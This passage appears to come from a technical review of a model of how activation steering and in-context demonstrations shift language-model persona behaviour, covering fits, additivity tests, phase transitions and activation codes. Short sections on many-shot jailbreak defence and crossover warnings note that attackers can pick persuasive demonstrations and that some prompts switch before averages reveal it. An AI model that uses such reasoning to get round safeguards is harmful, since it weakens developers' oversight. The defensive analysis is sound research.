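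Averaging can hide differences in how steering affects individual prompts. Suppose every prompt starts at log-odds of −2, and steering adds 3 on half of them and subtracts 1 on the other half. The average probability rises from 0.12 to 0.39, the same rise as if steering had added 1.55 to the log-odds of every prompt. The belief dynamics model's close fit to averages therefore doesn't rule out large differences between prompts.

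The personas they chose may also be more reliable than most of Braun's sets, because they picked concepts on which they expected steering to work well and their models are newer than Llama 2. Other behaviours respond much less to steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports, in its review of earlier work, that Tan and colleagues found many behaviours they could not steer at any layer or strength, and that some concepts consistently moved in the direction opposite to the one intended. It also cites evidence that models are often easier to steer one way than the other, whereas the belief dynamics model uses the same a for positive and negative m.

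Braun could partly predict which sets would respond well. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences, whose average is the steering vector, pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers formed well-separated groups along the vector. If all the differences pointed in the same direction, their average length would equal the vector's length. It was about twice the vector's length in the best sets and more than four times in the worst. For differences of similar length, these ratios correspond to typical angles of about 60 and 75 degrees from the steering vector, so even in the best sets the differences were far from sharing a single direction.

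Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or five demonstrations, and none produced clearly more reliable vectors. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same question sets. Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple to capture how models represent many behaviours.

An exploratory experiment by Bigelow and colleagues also suggests that the direction depends on context. They recomputed the psychopathy vector with demonstrations before each training question. Adding even one demonstration sharply changed the vector's direction. The new vectors also had a weaker effect than the original, even after being rescaled to its length. Both members of each pair contain the demonstrations, so the demonstrations should have cancelled in the subtraction if the concept had one fixed direction.

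## Demonstrations and steering vectors together

In the full model of Bigelow and colleagues, demonstrations and a steering vector each add their own term to the log-odds of a persona:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

No term contains both m and N, so neither intervention should change the strength of the other. Experiments that vary only the prompt or only the vector can't test this.

### The crossover point

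Steering moves the crossover point because a·m + b takes the place of b in its formula:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The worked example had b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With a = 1, the formula becomes N* = (4 − m)². The crossover comes after 25 demonstrations for m = −1, 16 for m = 0, 9 for m = 1 and 4 for m = 2. The table gives the belief at each combination.

| Demonstrations (N) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
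|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Raising m from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the belief after 16 demonstrations, but only 0.03 with no demonstrations and 0.01 after 64. The log-odds rise by exactly 1 in all three cases. So the effects of steering and demonstrations add in log-odds, but steering's effect on the probability depends strongly on the number of demonstrations.

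The number of demonstrations that a unit of steering replaces also varies. Going from m = −1 to m = 0 saves nine demonstrations, the next unit saves seven and the one after that saves five. This follows from the discount. Late demonstrations add little, so it takes many of them to make up for a negative vector. (If a·m + b is positive, which here means m above 4, the model starts with a belief above one half and there is no crossover.)

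The same arithmetic applies to defending a model against many-shot jailbreaks. In this example, m would have to be below −7.3 to keep 128 demonstrations from reaching the crossover, a value far outside the range in which the formula held for Llama 3.1 8B. At m = −3 the crossover comes after 49 demonstrations, so a negative vector would mean the attack needs more demonstrations but would not prevent it.

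### The grid experiment

For each of five personas, Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the answer matching the persona at every combination of 25 prompt lengths (from 0 to 128 demonstrations) and 33 steering magnitudes (21 of them between −1 and 1). For each combination, they averaged over 100 prompts with randomly drawn demonstrations and a random test question.

The 29 magnitudes used for the fit give 725 averages for each persona and model. The researchers fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to these averages. Because the models adopt these personas quickly, many of the averages lie on a long plateau close to 1, and the researchers weighted the fit so that the plateau would not dominate it.

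To test the formula on unseen data, they divided the 29 magnitudes into ten groups of neighbouring values, nine of three and one of two. They left out one group at a time, fitted the formula to the others and predicted the results for the omitted group at all 25 prompt lengths. The table shows the correlation r between predictions and measurements, where 1 means the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

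| Test | r, answer probabilities | r, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits with a high prior | 0.87 | not given |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

The formula worked as well for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the smaller ones, although the larger model needed fewer demonstrations.

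The high-prior traits included an interest in science or music and a desire to create allies. Models' answers readily match these traits without demonstrations, so b should be higher while the rest of the formula stays the same. Steering still moved the answers along a similar curve.

In the sentiment test, the model labels sentences of financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations permute the labels, so each has a new meaning. The steering vector is the average activation with permuted labels minus the average with normal ones. The model needed many more demonstrations than it did for the personas, but the same formula described its answers. This is useful evidence because a persona theory could easily have failed on a task with three possible answers and no character to adopt.

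### What the correlations leave open

For a fixed α, the belief dynamics model is a logistic regression on m and N^(1−α). People also use logistic regression to model loan defaults and drug responses, without supposing that anything is updating a belief. Bigelow and colleagues estimate the prior log-odds b from the same answers they use the formula to explain, so a good fit doesn't show that b represents a prior belief.

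Most of the predictions were also interpolations. If the missing magnitudes are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the fit still includes measurements at 0.3 and 0.7 for every prompt length. In the worked example, changing m by 0.2 changes the belief by at most 0.05, so copying the nearest measured cell would give good predictions. No test held out a prompt length, so none showed whether the formula can extend a learning curve to prompts longer than those it was fitted to.

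When most cells are near 0 or 1, correlation can be high even if a formula predicts the cells in between poorly. Suppose 40% of the cells have a probability of 0, 40% have a probability of 1, and the remaining 20% are spread evenly in between. A formula that predicts the 0s and 1s correctly and gives 0.5 for every other cell has a correlation of 0.96, although it doesn't describe how the model moves from one region to the other. The real grid is less extreme, but even with an r of 0.98 there can be sizeable errors in the transition, where the theory makes its most interesting predictions.

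The correlations for N* concern the transition directly, but high values are easy to achieve here too. In the worked example, the true crossover points follow the curve (4 − m)². Over the 29 magnitudes from −3 to 3, a straight line in m correlates with them at 0.97, even though the theory rules out a straight line, which would mean each unit of steering replaces the same number of demonstrations. Reporting the typical error in N*, in demonstrations, would be more informative. An error of two demonstrations matters much more when N* is 4 than when it is 49.

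The lower correlation for high-prior traits is equally hard to interpret. When a model starts close to the matching answer, its probabilities cover a narrower range, so errors of the same size produce a lower r. Some of the misfit may also be real, because Bigelow and colleagues note that belief in these traits sometimes rises more sharply or levels off earlier than for other traits.

### How to test whether the effects add

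The obvious test of additivity is to fit a second formula that allows the two interventions to affect each other:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α) + δ·m·N^(1−α)

If δ is positive, steering towards the persona increases the effect of each demonstration. If it is negative, the vector has less effect as the prompt grows. Additivity is the claim that δ = 0. Bigelow and colleagues report no fit with an interaction term and no comparison with a rival formula. Their results therefore show that an additive formula describes the grid well, but leave open whether another formula would describe it better.

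A sizeable interaction could be hard to see in their data. In the worked example with δ = 0.1, steering at m = 1 increases the effect of the demonstrations by 10%, but fitting the additive formula with a larger a can compensate for this. With a = 1.4 instead of 1, the formula stays within about 0.05 of the true probabilities at every prompt length for all m between −1 and 1, a range that includes 21 of the 29 magnitudes. At m = 3 with no demonstrations, the true probability is 0.27, while the additive formula gives 0.55. But steering also starts to break the model at large magnitudes, so a mismatch there could come from either that or the interaction.

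The grid already contains the data for a stricter test, one that doesn't depend on the form of the learning curve. Let L(m, N) be the log-odds measured at magnitude m after N demonstrations. If the effects add, then

L(m, N) = L(m, 0) + L(0, N) − L(0, 0)

In the worked example, L(0, 0) is −4. The vector alone raises it to −3 at m = 1, and nine demonstrations alone raise it to −1. The prediction for both together is −3 − 1 + 4 = 0, a belief of one half. A researcher could measure the responses to steering alone and to demonstrations alone, then use them to predict the response to every combination of the two. In a test of this kind on a single combination, the prediction fit the corrigibility scores of Panickssery and colleagues better than their hallucination scores.

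Averaging over prompts can make such a test misleading if a vector moves some questions the wrong way, as Braun found. In the earlier example, steering added 3 to the log-odds on half the prompts and subtracted 1 on the other half. When every prompt started at −2, the average probability rose as much as if steering had added 1.55 to every prompt. If demonstrations first raise every prompt to log-odds of 2, steering still shifts each prompt's log-odds by the same amount, but the average probability falls from 0.88 to 0.86, as if steering had subtracted 0.17 from every prompt.

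In this example, the effects add exactly within every prompt, but the averages across prompts show a large interaction. An interaction test should therefore use individual prompts and allow for differences in how strongly each one responds. The example is also encouraging for the theory, because if the averages are additive over the whole grid, individual prompts can't differ as sharply as these do.

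Whether the effects of several prompt cues add also depends on the scale of measurement. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, combined many irrelevant details, such as the animals in a list. A sum of the details' separate effects on the log-odds typically explained about 75% of the variance in answers to new prompts. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, put two kinds of hints about a user's identity into the same conversation. The resulting changes in the activations largely added up, but the change in the models' film recommendations, measured as a distance between plot summaries, was 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes.

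Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, explicitly tested for interactions using three sales messages aimed at an AI shopping assistant. They found none, either in log-odds or in the extra price the assistant would accept, but with only six product pairs they could not rule out moderate interactions.

### Prompts and vectors in written summaries

In ordinary use, people are more likely to combine a vector with an instruction than with dozens of demonstrations. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) did this for summaries of news articles, chats and scientific papers. They built vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, and also prompted for more of the property when m was positive and less when it was negative. The combination controlled the summaries more strongly than either method alone.

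For Gemma 3 12B, combining the instruction with the steering vector moved average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction at m = ±0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The vector alone needed a magnitude of about 1.5 to do the same. If the effects add, the instruction had about the same effect as one unit of steering. The combination's advantage over the vector alone shrank at larger magnitudes, which Braun and colleagues describe as a diminishing synergy. An additive model can explain this without synergy, because a constant shift changes the score less as the score nears its limit.

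The most striking result was that toxicity in Llama 3.2 3B rose strongly at moderate steering magnitudes only when the researchers used the prompt and the vector together. Additive effects on the log-odds predict this pattern for a behaviour that training has made very improbable, even though it looks like an interaction. Suppose the log-odds of a toxic summary start at −6, and the prompt and the vector each add 3. Either one alone raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.05, which is easy to overlook in a sample of summaries, while both together raise it to 0.50.

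The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a true interaction. Braun and colleagues scored finished summaries with classifiers and word lists, so there are no log-odds to add. They also only paired instructions with vectors that pushed in the same direction. A full test would include opposing pairs, such as an instruction to be cheerful with a vector for gloom. Their result is still useful in practice. A moderate vector with an instruction gave the best balance between control and quality, because large magnitudes led to invented facts and repeated words, while prompting hardly affected quality.

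The formula is also hard to apply to free text, which has no obvious equivalent of N. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks a model's beliefs as it reads a story and shows that changing the model's activations changes the path these beliefs take. But one passage can carry far more evidence than another of the same length, so the paper models this path without a formula for how fast evidence accumulates.

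### One preference vector under six personas

In the belief dynamics model, a depends on the vector and the concept but not on the prompt. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using one vector and six persona prompts. They offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict how much the model, in its normal role as an assistant, preferred each task. They used the probe's weights as the steering vector.

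The researchers added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. They repeated this under six persona prompts, including an evil persona whose preferences were negatively correlated with the assistant's. On average, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.05 when they steered against it to about 0.95 when they steered towards it. The rise was between 0.81 and 0.96 for every persona.

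These results differ more between personas in log-odds than in probability. The researchers steered towards each task of a pair in turn, so the probability of choosing the steered task is 0.5 without steering and changes symmetrically around that value. A rise of 0.81 means going from 0.095 to 0.905, a change of 4.5 in log-odds. A rise of 0.96 means going from 0.02 to 0.98, a change of 7.8. The vector's effect therefore differed between personas by a factor of about 1.7. This figure is rough because the probabilities are averages over many pairs, but it suggests that a prompt can change how strongly a vector works, which the additive formula does not allow.

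The balanced design also cancels out the effect of the persona's own preferences. If the evil persona prefers a harmful task, that preference works in the same direction as the vector when the researchers steer towards the harmful task, and in the opposite direction when they steer towards the harmless one. The experiment therefore tests whether steering has a similar effect across prompts, but not whether the separate effects of the prompt and the vector add up to their joint effect.

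In open-ended conversation, the same vector seemed to amplify whichever persona was active. Positive steering made the evil persona appear more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. When the model was acting as the normal assistant, steering changed its behaviour but did not make it measurably more evil.

Whether this contradicts additivity depends on the choice of concept c. If c is an evil persona, the vector increases belief in c under one prompt and not under another, which is an interaction. But if c is something like "act on what the current character values", the vector could increase belief in c equally under every prompt, and the prompt would determine the resulting behavior. The belief account doesn't specify in advance which concept a vector belongs to. Choosing the concept after seeing the results can often avoid an interaction, so a fair test would need to fix the concept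 and its measurement first. Gilg and colleagues present the amplification cautiously, and their examples of it are individual transcripts.

### The same text as a prompt and as a vector

If prompts and vectors both change belief in the same concept, we should be able to express the strength of one in units of the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in log-odds in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They wrote descriptions of risk-seeking and risk-averse people, and instructions to take or avoid risks. They used each text once as a system prompt and once as the source of a steering vector. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters then answered two personality questionnaires and played two gambling games, one with cards and one with a balloon that bursts if the player pumps it too many times.

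At a magnitude of 1, the prompt's effect was larger than the vector's by a median factor of 11. Kocielnik and colleagues scaled each vector to the typical spread of the activations along its direction and added it at several layers, and a different scaling would have given a different factor. *What Can We Actually Steer?* compared the resulting behaviour instead of log-odds. In that comparison, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4) but much lower on persona archetypes (67.1 against 88.7).

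How the gap changed with magnitude is more informative than the factor of 11. The table shows the vector's effect divided by the effect of the same text as a prompt, so 1 means the two were equally strong. "Behaviour" refers to the games and "self-report" to the questionnaires.

| Source text | Behaviour, m = 1 | Behaviour, m = 8 | Self-report, m = 1 | Self-report, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent, card game | 0.28 | 3.32 | 0.81 | 5.94 |
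| Statement of intent, balloon game | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 8.20 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

A text might affect the answers, whether it is used as a prompt or a vector, only by changing the belief that the model is a risk-taker. If so, and if the log-odds of every answer change in proportion to the log-odds of that belief, the ratio of the vector's effect to the prompt's effect should be the same for the games as for the questionnaires. For the balloon text, the ratio was 0.04 for the game and 0.92 for the questionnaires, a 23-fold difference. Models rarely answered the balloon question with a bare number, so the log-odds for that game are based on answers that held about 4% of the probability. But the ratio for the card text was also lower for its game than for the questionnaires, by a factor of about three.

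The simplest explanation is that the prompt and the vector changed different mixtures of concepts. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that control what a model reports about its risk-taking are almost at right angles to those that control how it plays. A prompt may affect both, while a vector built from the same words affects mainly one. Prompts shifted the balance towards behaviour in 21 of 28 comparisons. The belief account can accommodate this by treating the self-description and the playing strategy as two concepts, but then belief in a single "risk-taking persona" doesn't explain both.

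Kocielnik and colleagues never used a prompt and the vector derived from it at the same time, so they didn't test additivity. Their results do show why the number of demonstrations that match a vector's effect in the grid experiment may not hold for other questions. A vector equivalent to seven demonstrations on a psychopathy questionnaire could be equivalent to far fewer, or more, in a task that requires the model to act.

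### A vector applied once

The additive formula also leaves out when the vector acts. In their coin-toss experiments, Li and colleagues steered models with the difference between activations on records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. When they added the vector at every position, it shifted the log-odds by a constant amount that new tosses did not remove, as the belief dynamics model requires. They point out that Bigelow and colleagues' vectors also act throughout the text that contains the evidence.

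In the other version, they added the vector only at the last few positions of the old record. This changed the prediction as intended, but in two of the models, 16 new tosses removed most of the change. Llama 3.1 8B kept at most 12% of it, compared with 42% when real tosses had produced the same difference in prediction. Qwen3 8B kept at most 24%, compared with 43%. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place, so the models were responding to the new evidence and not just to the distance from the steered positions.

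Bayes' rule carries a change in the prior odds through every later update, so a vector that changed the prior should not need to be added again. In these two models, however, the constant term in the log-odds seems to depend on adding the vector at each new token. The results are consistent with the formula a·m + b + γN^(1−α) as a description of continuous steering, but they count against the idea that the vector gives the model a new prior, which it then retains and combines with the evidence.

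Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. When the researchers steered 16 positions once, it kept 40% of the change after 16 tosses, compared with 29% for real evidence. Three-quarters of this model's layers carry a running summary forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens, which might preserve a single intervention. The model is also larger and newer than the other two, so the cause is unclear.

A further test by Li and colleagues supports the theory's claim that vectors change the prior while demonstrations supply the evidence. They tried to make a record of 8 tosses count for as much as a record of 64 by adding the average difference in activations between the two kinds of record. The vectors could change what the models predicted, but not how much evidence it took to change the prediction again. In Llama 3.1 8B, the short record still counted for only as much as 3 to 5 new tosses, compared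 with 17 for the long one. In Qwen3.8-27B, it counted for as much as 2 to 3, compared with 21.

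## Whether the sudden shifts are phase transitions

Bigelow and colleagues use heatmaps to show how demonstrations and steering combine, plotting the probability of the persona's answer against the number of demonstrations N and the steering magnitude m. They describe two "phases" on these maps, one where belief in the persona c is above one half and one where belief in the complement c' is. The phase boundary is the curve of crossover points N*, which in the worked example is N = (4 − m)². They warn that behaviour "might suddenly and dramatically change" when a prompt or a vector crosses this boundary.

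### What physicists mean by the term

In physics, a phase transition is a point where some property of a material does not change smoothly. At a first-order transition the property jumps, as density does when water boils. At a continuous transition it doesn't jump, but there is still a sharp break in how it changes. Kadanoff (2009) stresses in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* that neither can happen in a finite system, because its behaviour comes from a sum of finitely many exponentials, which is always smooth. A magnet made of few atoms reverses gradually as the magnetic field changes direction. With more atoms the reversal gets steeper, but it becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinitely many.

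Kadanoff's simplest example is a single atom whose spin points up (+1) or down (−1) in a field of strength h. The average spin is tanh h, so the probability of up is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), a sigmoid with log-odds of 2h. The belief dynamics model uses the same formula for a language model's belief, with 2h equal to a·m + b + γN^(1−α), and a single isolated atom has no phase transition.

"Phase boundary" also means something weaker here than it does in physics. Below a critical temperature, a large magnet's magnetisation jumps from one direction to the other as the field passes through zero. Above that temperature, the magnetisation changes smoothly, and Kadanoff's phase diagram has no line there. The curve of N* resembles this second case. It marks where one answer becomes more probable than the other, but the probabilities change smoothly across it.

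The belief dynamics model does have a limit in which the change becomes a jump. Without steering, one can rewrite it as

belief = σ(|b| · [(N/N*)^(1−α) − 1])

so the curve approaches a step at N = N* as the prior log-odds b go to minus infinity. With b = −4, as in the worked example, belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between 7 and 29 demonstrations, a fourfold increase in N. With b = −40, it does so between 1,491 and 1,713, an increase of only 15%. That would look like a cliff on a chart of N/N*, although it takes ten times as many demonstrations as before.

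AI researchers often use the term more loosely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies it to "any abrupt change in a target behavior or metric of interest". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes qualitative shifts that may not be discontinuous. The persona shifts can qualify under these definitions, but how abrupt they look depends on how they are graphed.

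### How steep the switch is

At the crossover point, belief rises by 1/4 for each unit of log-odds, because the sigmoid's slope is p(1−p) and p is one half. The log-odds rise by (1−α)γN^(−α) per demonstration, so the slope against N is

(1−α)γ(N*)^(−α) / 4

To get the slope against log N, one multiplies by N*. Since γ(N*)^(1−α) equals |a·m + b| at the crossover, the result is

(1−α)|a·m + b| / 4

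The table gives both slopes for the worked example and the slope against N^(1−α), the axis Bigelow and colleagues use for their learning curves.

| Horizontal axis | Slope at m = 0 (N* = 16) | Slope at m = 2 (N* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| log N | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| N^(1−α) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Steering towards the persona makes the switch twice as steep on the first axis, half as steep on the second, and no different on the third, although all three plot the same beliefs. At m = 2, the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 11 demonstrations instead of 22, but N has to grow 30-fold instead of fourfold.

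Even the location of the steepest point depends on the axis. Without steering, and excluding the first demonstration, the curve is steepest after about 11 demonstrations when plotted against N and after about 20 when plotted against log N, while the crossover point is at 16.

### Whether less probable behaviours switch more sharply

The slope against log N depends on the prior but not on γ, the strength of the evidence. A lower prior should therefore make a behaviour switch later and more sharply on a log axis, while weaker demonstrations should delay the switch without changing the shape of the curve. In the worked example, doubling b to −8 and halving γ to 0.5 both move the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 64, but only the lower prior changes the slope.

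| Demonstrations (N) | Belief, lower prior (b = −8, γ = 1) | Belief, weaker evidence (b = −4, γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 144 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Slope against log N at N* | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the published curves, negative steering, which lowers the prior odds in this theory, delays the switch. The curves don't establish whether lower prior odds also make the switch sharper, because Bigelow and colleagues don't compare slopes on a log axis. They plot their learning curves on the one axis where the prior should not affect the slope. Some high-prior traits rise more sharply on that axis, which the formula allows only if those traits also have a larger γ.

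Comparing slopes would also test their explanation for why narcissism switches late, which they think is that its demonstrations are weak evidence. If they are right, and if narcissism's prior and α are similar to psychopathy's, the two curves should have the same shape on a log axis, with narcissism's further to the right. A steeper narcissism curve would suggest a lower prior instead. The same test could help explain why flipped sentiment labels need so many demonstrations and why Llama 3.1 70B needs so few.

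### Averages and single prompts

These slopes all describe averages over 100 random prompts. Bigelow and colleagues did not follow any one prompt as it grew. The steepest slope of an average curve cannot exceed the average of the individual curves' steepest slopes, so single prompts must, on average, switch at least as sharply as the fitted curve, and may switch much more sharply.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrated the problem with 50 simulated learners. Each jumped from about 50% correct to nearly 100% at a random moment, but their average rose smoothly. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that averaging has likewise made animals' learning look slower than it is.

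The gradual change in the worked example could also be an average of sudden jumps. If belief jumped from 0 to 1 on every prompt, with 27% of prompts having switched by 9 demonstrations, half by 16 and 73% by 25, the average would match the worked example at these points. A suitable spread of switching points would match it everywhere. But b and γ would then describe how prompts differ, and belief would never be one half on any individual prompt.

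Some evidence suggests that averages give a misleading picture of in-context learning. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) added up to 20 demonstrations one at a time, in many random orders. Average accuracy began to level off within the first eight demonstrations, but accuracy in individual orders did not plateau at fixed numbers of demonstrations.

Sharp switches also appear in single prompts. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern of heads and tails and asked whether a random process had produced it. As the sequence grew, the model's answer switched from a confident yes to a confident no, tracing an S-shaped curve. They took such curves as a sign of model selection, in which a model acts only on its most probable hypothesis, because they expected model averaging,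 which weights every hypothesis by its probability, to produce gradual change.

The later belief dynamics model undermines this argument because it averages over concepts and still produces S-curves. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern is twice as probable under the pattern as under a fair coin, so it adds 0.69 to an ideal reasoner's log-odds for the pattern. Belief in the pattern then rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in four flips, which looks like a jump in a sequence of several dozen.

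A researcher could see how single prompts behave by extending each prompt one demonstration at a time, asking the same persona questions at every step, and aligning the curves at the point where each crosses one half. Smith and Ell used this method on people learning to sort images and found that accuracy jumped by about 40 percentage points between two successive blocks of six trials. They caution that aligning noisy curves can create or exaggerate a jump, because the crossing is chosen to have low scores before it and high scores after it. They ran simulations and found almost no such distortion in the human data, but a researcher would need to repeat that check for language models.

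### Reorganised activations

Researchers have also found sudden changes inside models as the prompt grows. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) introduced the hidden-graph task that Kowalyshyn and colleagues later used. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and prompted the model with a random walk across it. With enough steps, the words' average activations arranged themselves like the grid. The activations of neighbouring words moved closest together shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

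Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, and the point where it sped up came later on larger grids, scaling as a power of grid size. Park and colleagues compare this to percolation, in which adding random links between points suddenly joins most of them into one connected cluster. Percolation has a continuous phase transition, but they call the comparison "still loose" because their graphs are small, and say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size at least a hundredfold.

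Their task is closer to a physical system than the persona experiments because researchers can increase its size. The most relevant evidence for a phase transition would be a break that gets sharper on larger graphs, but the power law describes only where the break occurs. They located the break by fitting two joined straight lines, a method that finds a breakpoint in any curve that bends, including the worked example's smooth belief curve on a log axis.

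Findings from two later papers also make a single switch from one state to another less likely. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on two graphs, the activations contained both graphs at once, in separate directions. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often form the new arrangement without being able to use it, which means a change in the activations need not change behaviour. Longer prompts did not help the models predict the next word.

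### Transitions during training

Many of the transitions reported for in-context learning happen during training, while the weights are changing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that, partway through training, models with more than one layer abruptly become better at using context. Before this change, predictions largely stop improving after about the 50th token of a text, but once it has happened they keep improving past that point. The paper links the change to induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

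Some of this work uses the physicists' definition of a phase transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives order parameters, the quantities that distinguish one phase from another, for a network that learns to copy from its context. The loss drops discontinuously with standard softmax attention, as in a first-order transition, but continuously with a simplified linear form of attention.

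Transitions can also depend on the variety of the training data. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small networks on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks shifted from behaving as if they were choosing among memorised tasks towards working out new tasks from the prompt. The shift disappeared over the range the researchers could test when the amount of data per rare task stayed fixed. Making the networks wider only delayed the shift.

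In these studies, different phases can correspond to different mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced the phases of a two-layer network to four separate circuits, each imitating a different Bayesian predictor. In the persona experiments, by contrast, one formula with the same constants describes both sides of the boundary. The change is also temporary, because each new prompt starts again from N = 0.

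### What a predicted crossover could warn about

If the switch is smooth, a developer who tracks log-odds can detect it long before the answers change noticeably. For example, a persona with b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 crosses over at 64 demonstrations. After 16, its probability is still only 0.018, which could be mistaken for a harmless error rate, but its log-odds have already risen from −8 to −4, halfway to the crossover.

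N* is a poor safety limit, however, because harmful behaviour matters well before it becomes the most probable outcome. The number of demonstrations at which belief reaches any probability p is

N = ([log(p/(1−p)) − a·m − b] / γ)^(1/(1−α))

provided the expression in the outer brackets isn't negative. For this persona, the probability reaches 5% after about 26 demonstrations. In the original worked example, with b = −4, it does so after about one, although N* is 16.

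Predicting N* from short prompts alone would be risky. With b = −8 and γ = 1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the crossover from 64 demonstrations to 181. Bigelow and colleagues did not hold out the longer prompts in any of their tests, so the accuracy of such predictions is unknown.

The prediction also applies to randomly chosen demonstrations, but an attacker can search for the most persuasive ones. If single prompts switch abruptly at different points, some will switch long before the average does, and developers won't be able to detect these from the average log-odds. Finally, a developer can calculate N* only for a behaviour that someone has already thought to test.

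## How beliefs are represented in the activations

The derivation of the steering term a·m assumed log-odds coding, in which a concept's log-odds rise linearly as the activation moves along one direction. Other research suggests probability coding, in which the activation is a weighted average of several vectors, one per concept, and the weights are the concepts' probabilities. The two are easy to confuse because belief can be described as "linear in the activations" under either one, but they imply different effects for a steering vector.

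### The same push under two codes

Take a concept c, its complement c' and a belief p in c. Under log-odds coding, the activation contains the term

log(p/(1−p)) · u

where u is a fixed direction. Under probability coding, it contains

p·θ + (1 − p)·θ' = θ' + p·(θ − θ')

where θ is the vector for certainty in c and θ' the vector for certainty in c'. In both cases, a change of belief moves the activation along a straight line. With log-odds coding the line has no ends, because the log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. With probability coding it is a segment that runs from θ' to θ.

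Adding a fixed vector along the line changes the log-odds by a fixed amount if the line encodes log-odds, or the probability by a fixed amount if it encodes probability. For example, the vector might be just large enough to raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Belief before | After the push, log-odds coding | After the push, probability coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
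| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.991 | 1.18 |

The last entry is not a probability because the push has carried the activation past the end of the segment. Probability coding does not specify what later layers do with such an activation. Under probability coding, the same push also adds 2.6 to the log-odds of a belief of 0.02 but only 0.85 to those of a belief of 0.5, so the effects of steering and demonstrations would not add in log-odds.

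A code that is linear in the probability p is hard to tell apart from one that is linear in the log-odds when beliefs are moderate. Between beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, a straight line in p can match the log-odds to within 0.08, so distinguishing the two codes requires beliefs near 0 or 1.

In the persona grid, Bigelow and colleagues found that the matching answer was close to certain after long prompts at every steering magnitude in the range they fitted, including negative ones. Under probability coding, a downward push of the size in the table should have lowered a belief of 0.98 to 0.78, whereas log-odds coding predicts 0.95. The near-certain answers therefore favour log-odds coding at the layer they steered, but the evidence is indirect because later layers might have undone part of the push.

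### Belief-state geometry

Probability coding originated in work on small transformers. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained these networks on sequences from hidden Markov models. An observer of such a sequence can't see the hidden state, but can assign a probability to each possible state and update the probabilities after every token. These probabilities form the observer's belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

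For one of the processes, an ideal observer's belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear projection of the network's activations that would reproduce these belief states, and the projection they found also showed the fractal.

A linear projection preserves proportions along a straight line, whereas converting the triangle to log-odds stretches the regions near its edges out to infinity. A linear map that recovers the triangle, including the detail near its edges, is therefore evidence that these networks encode probabilities rather than log-odds. However, these beliefs are about the current state of a process, which can change during a prompt, while a persona or task stays the same throughout.

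### Weights that track the exact posterior

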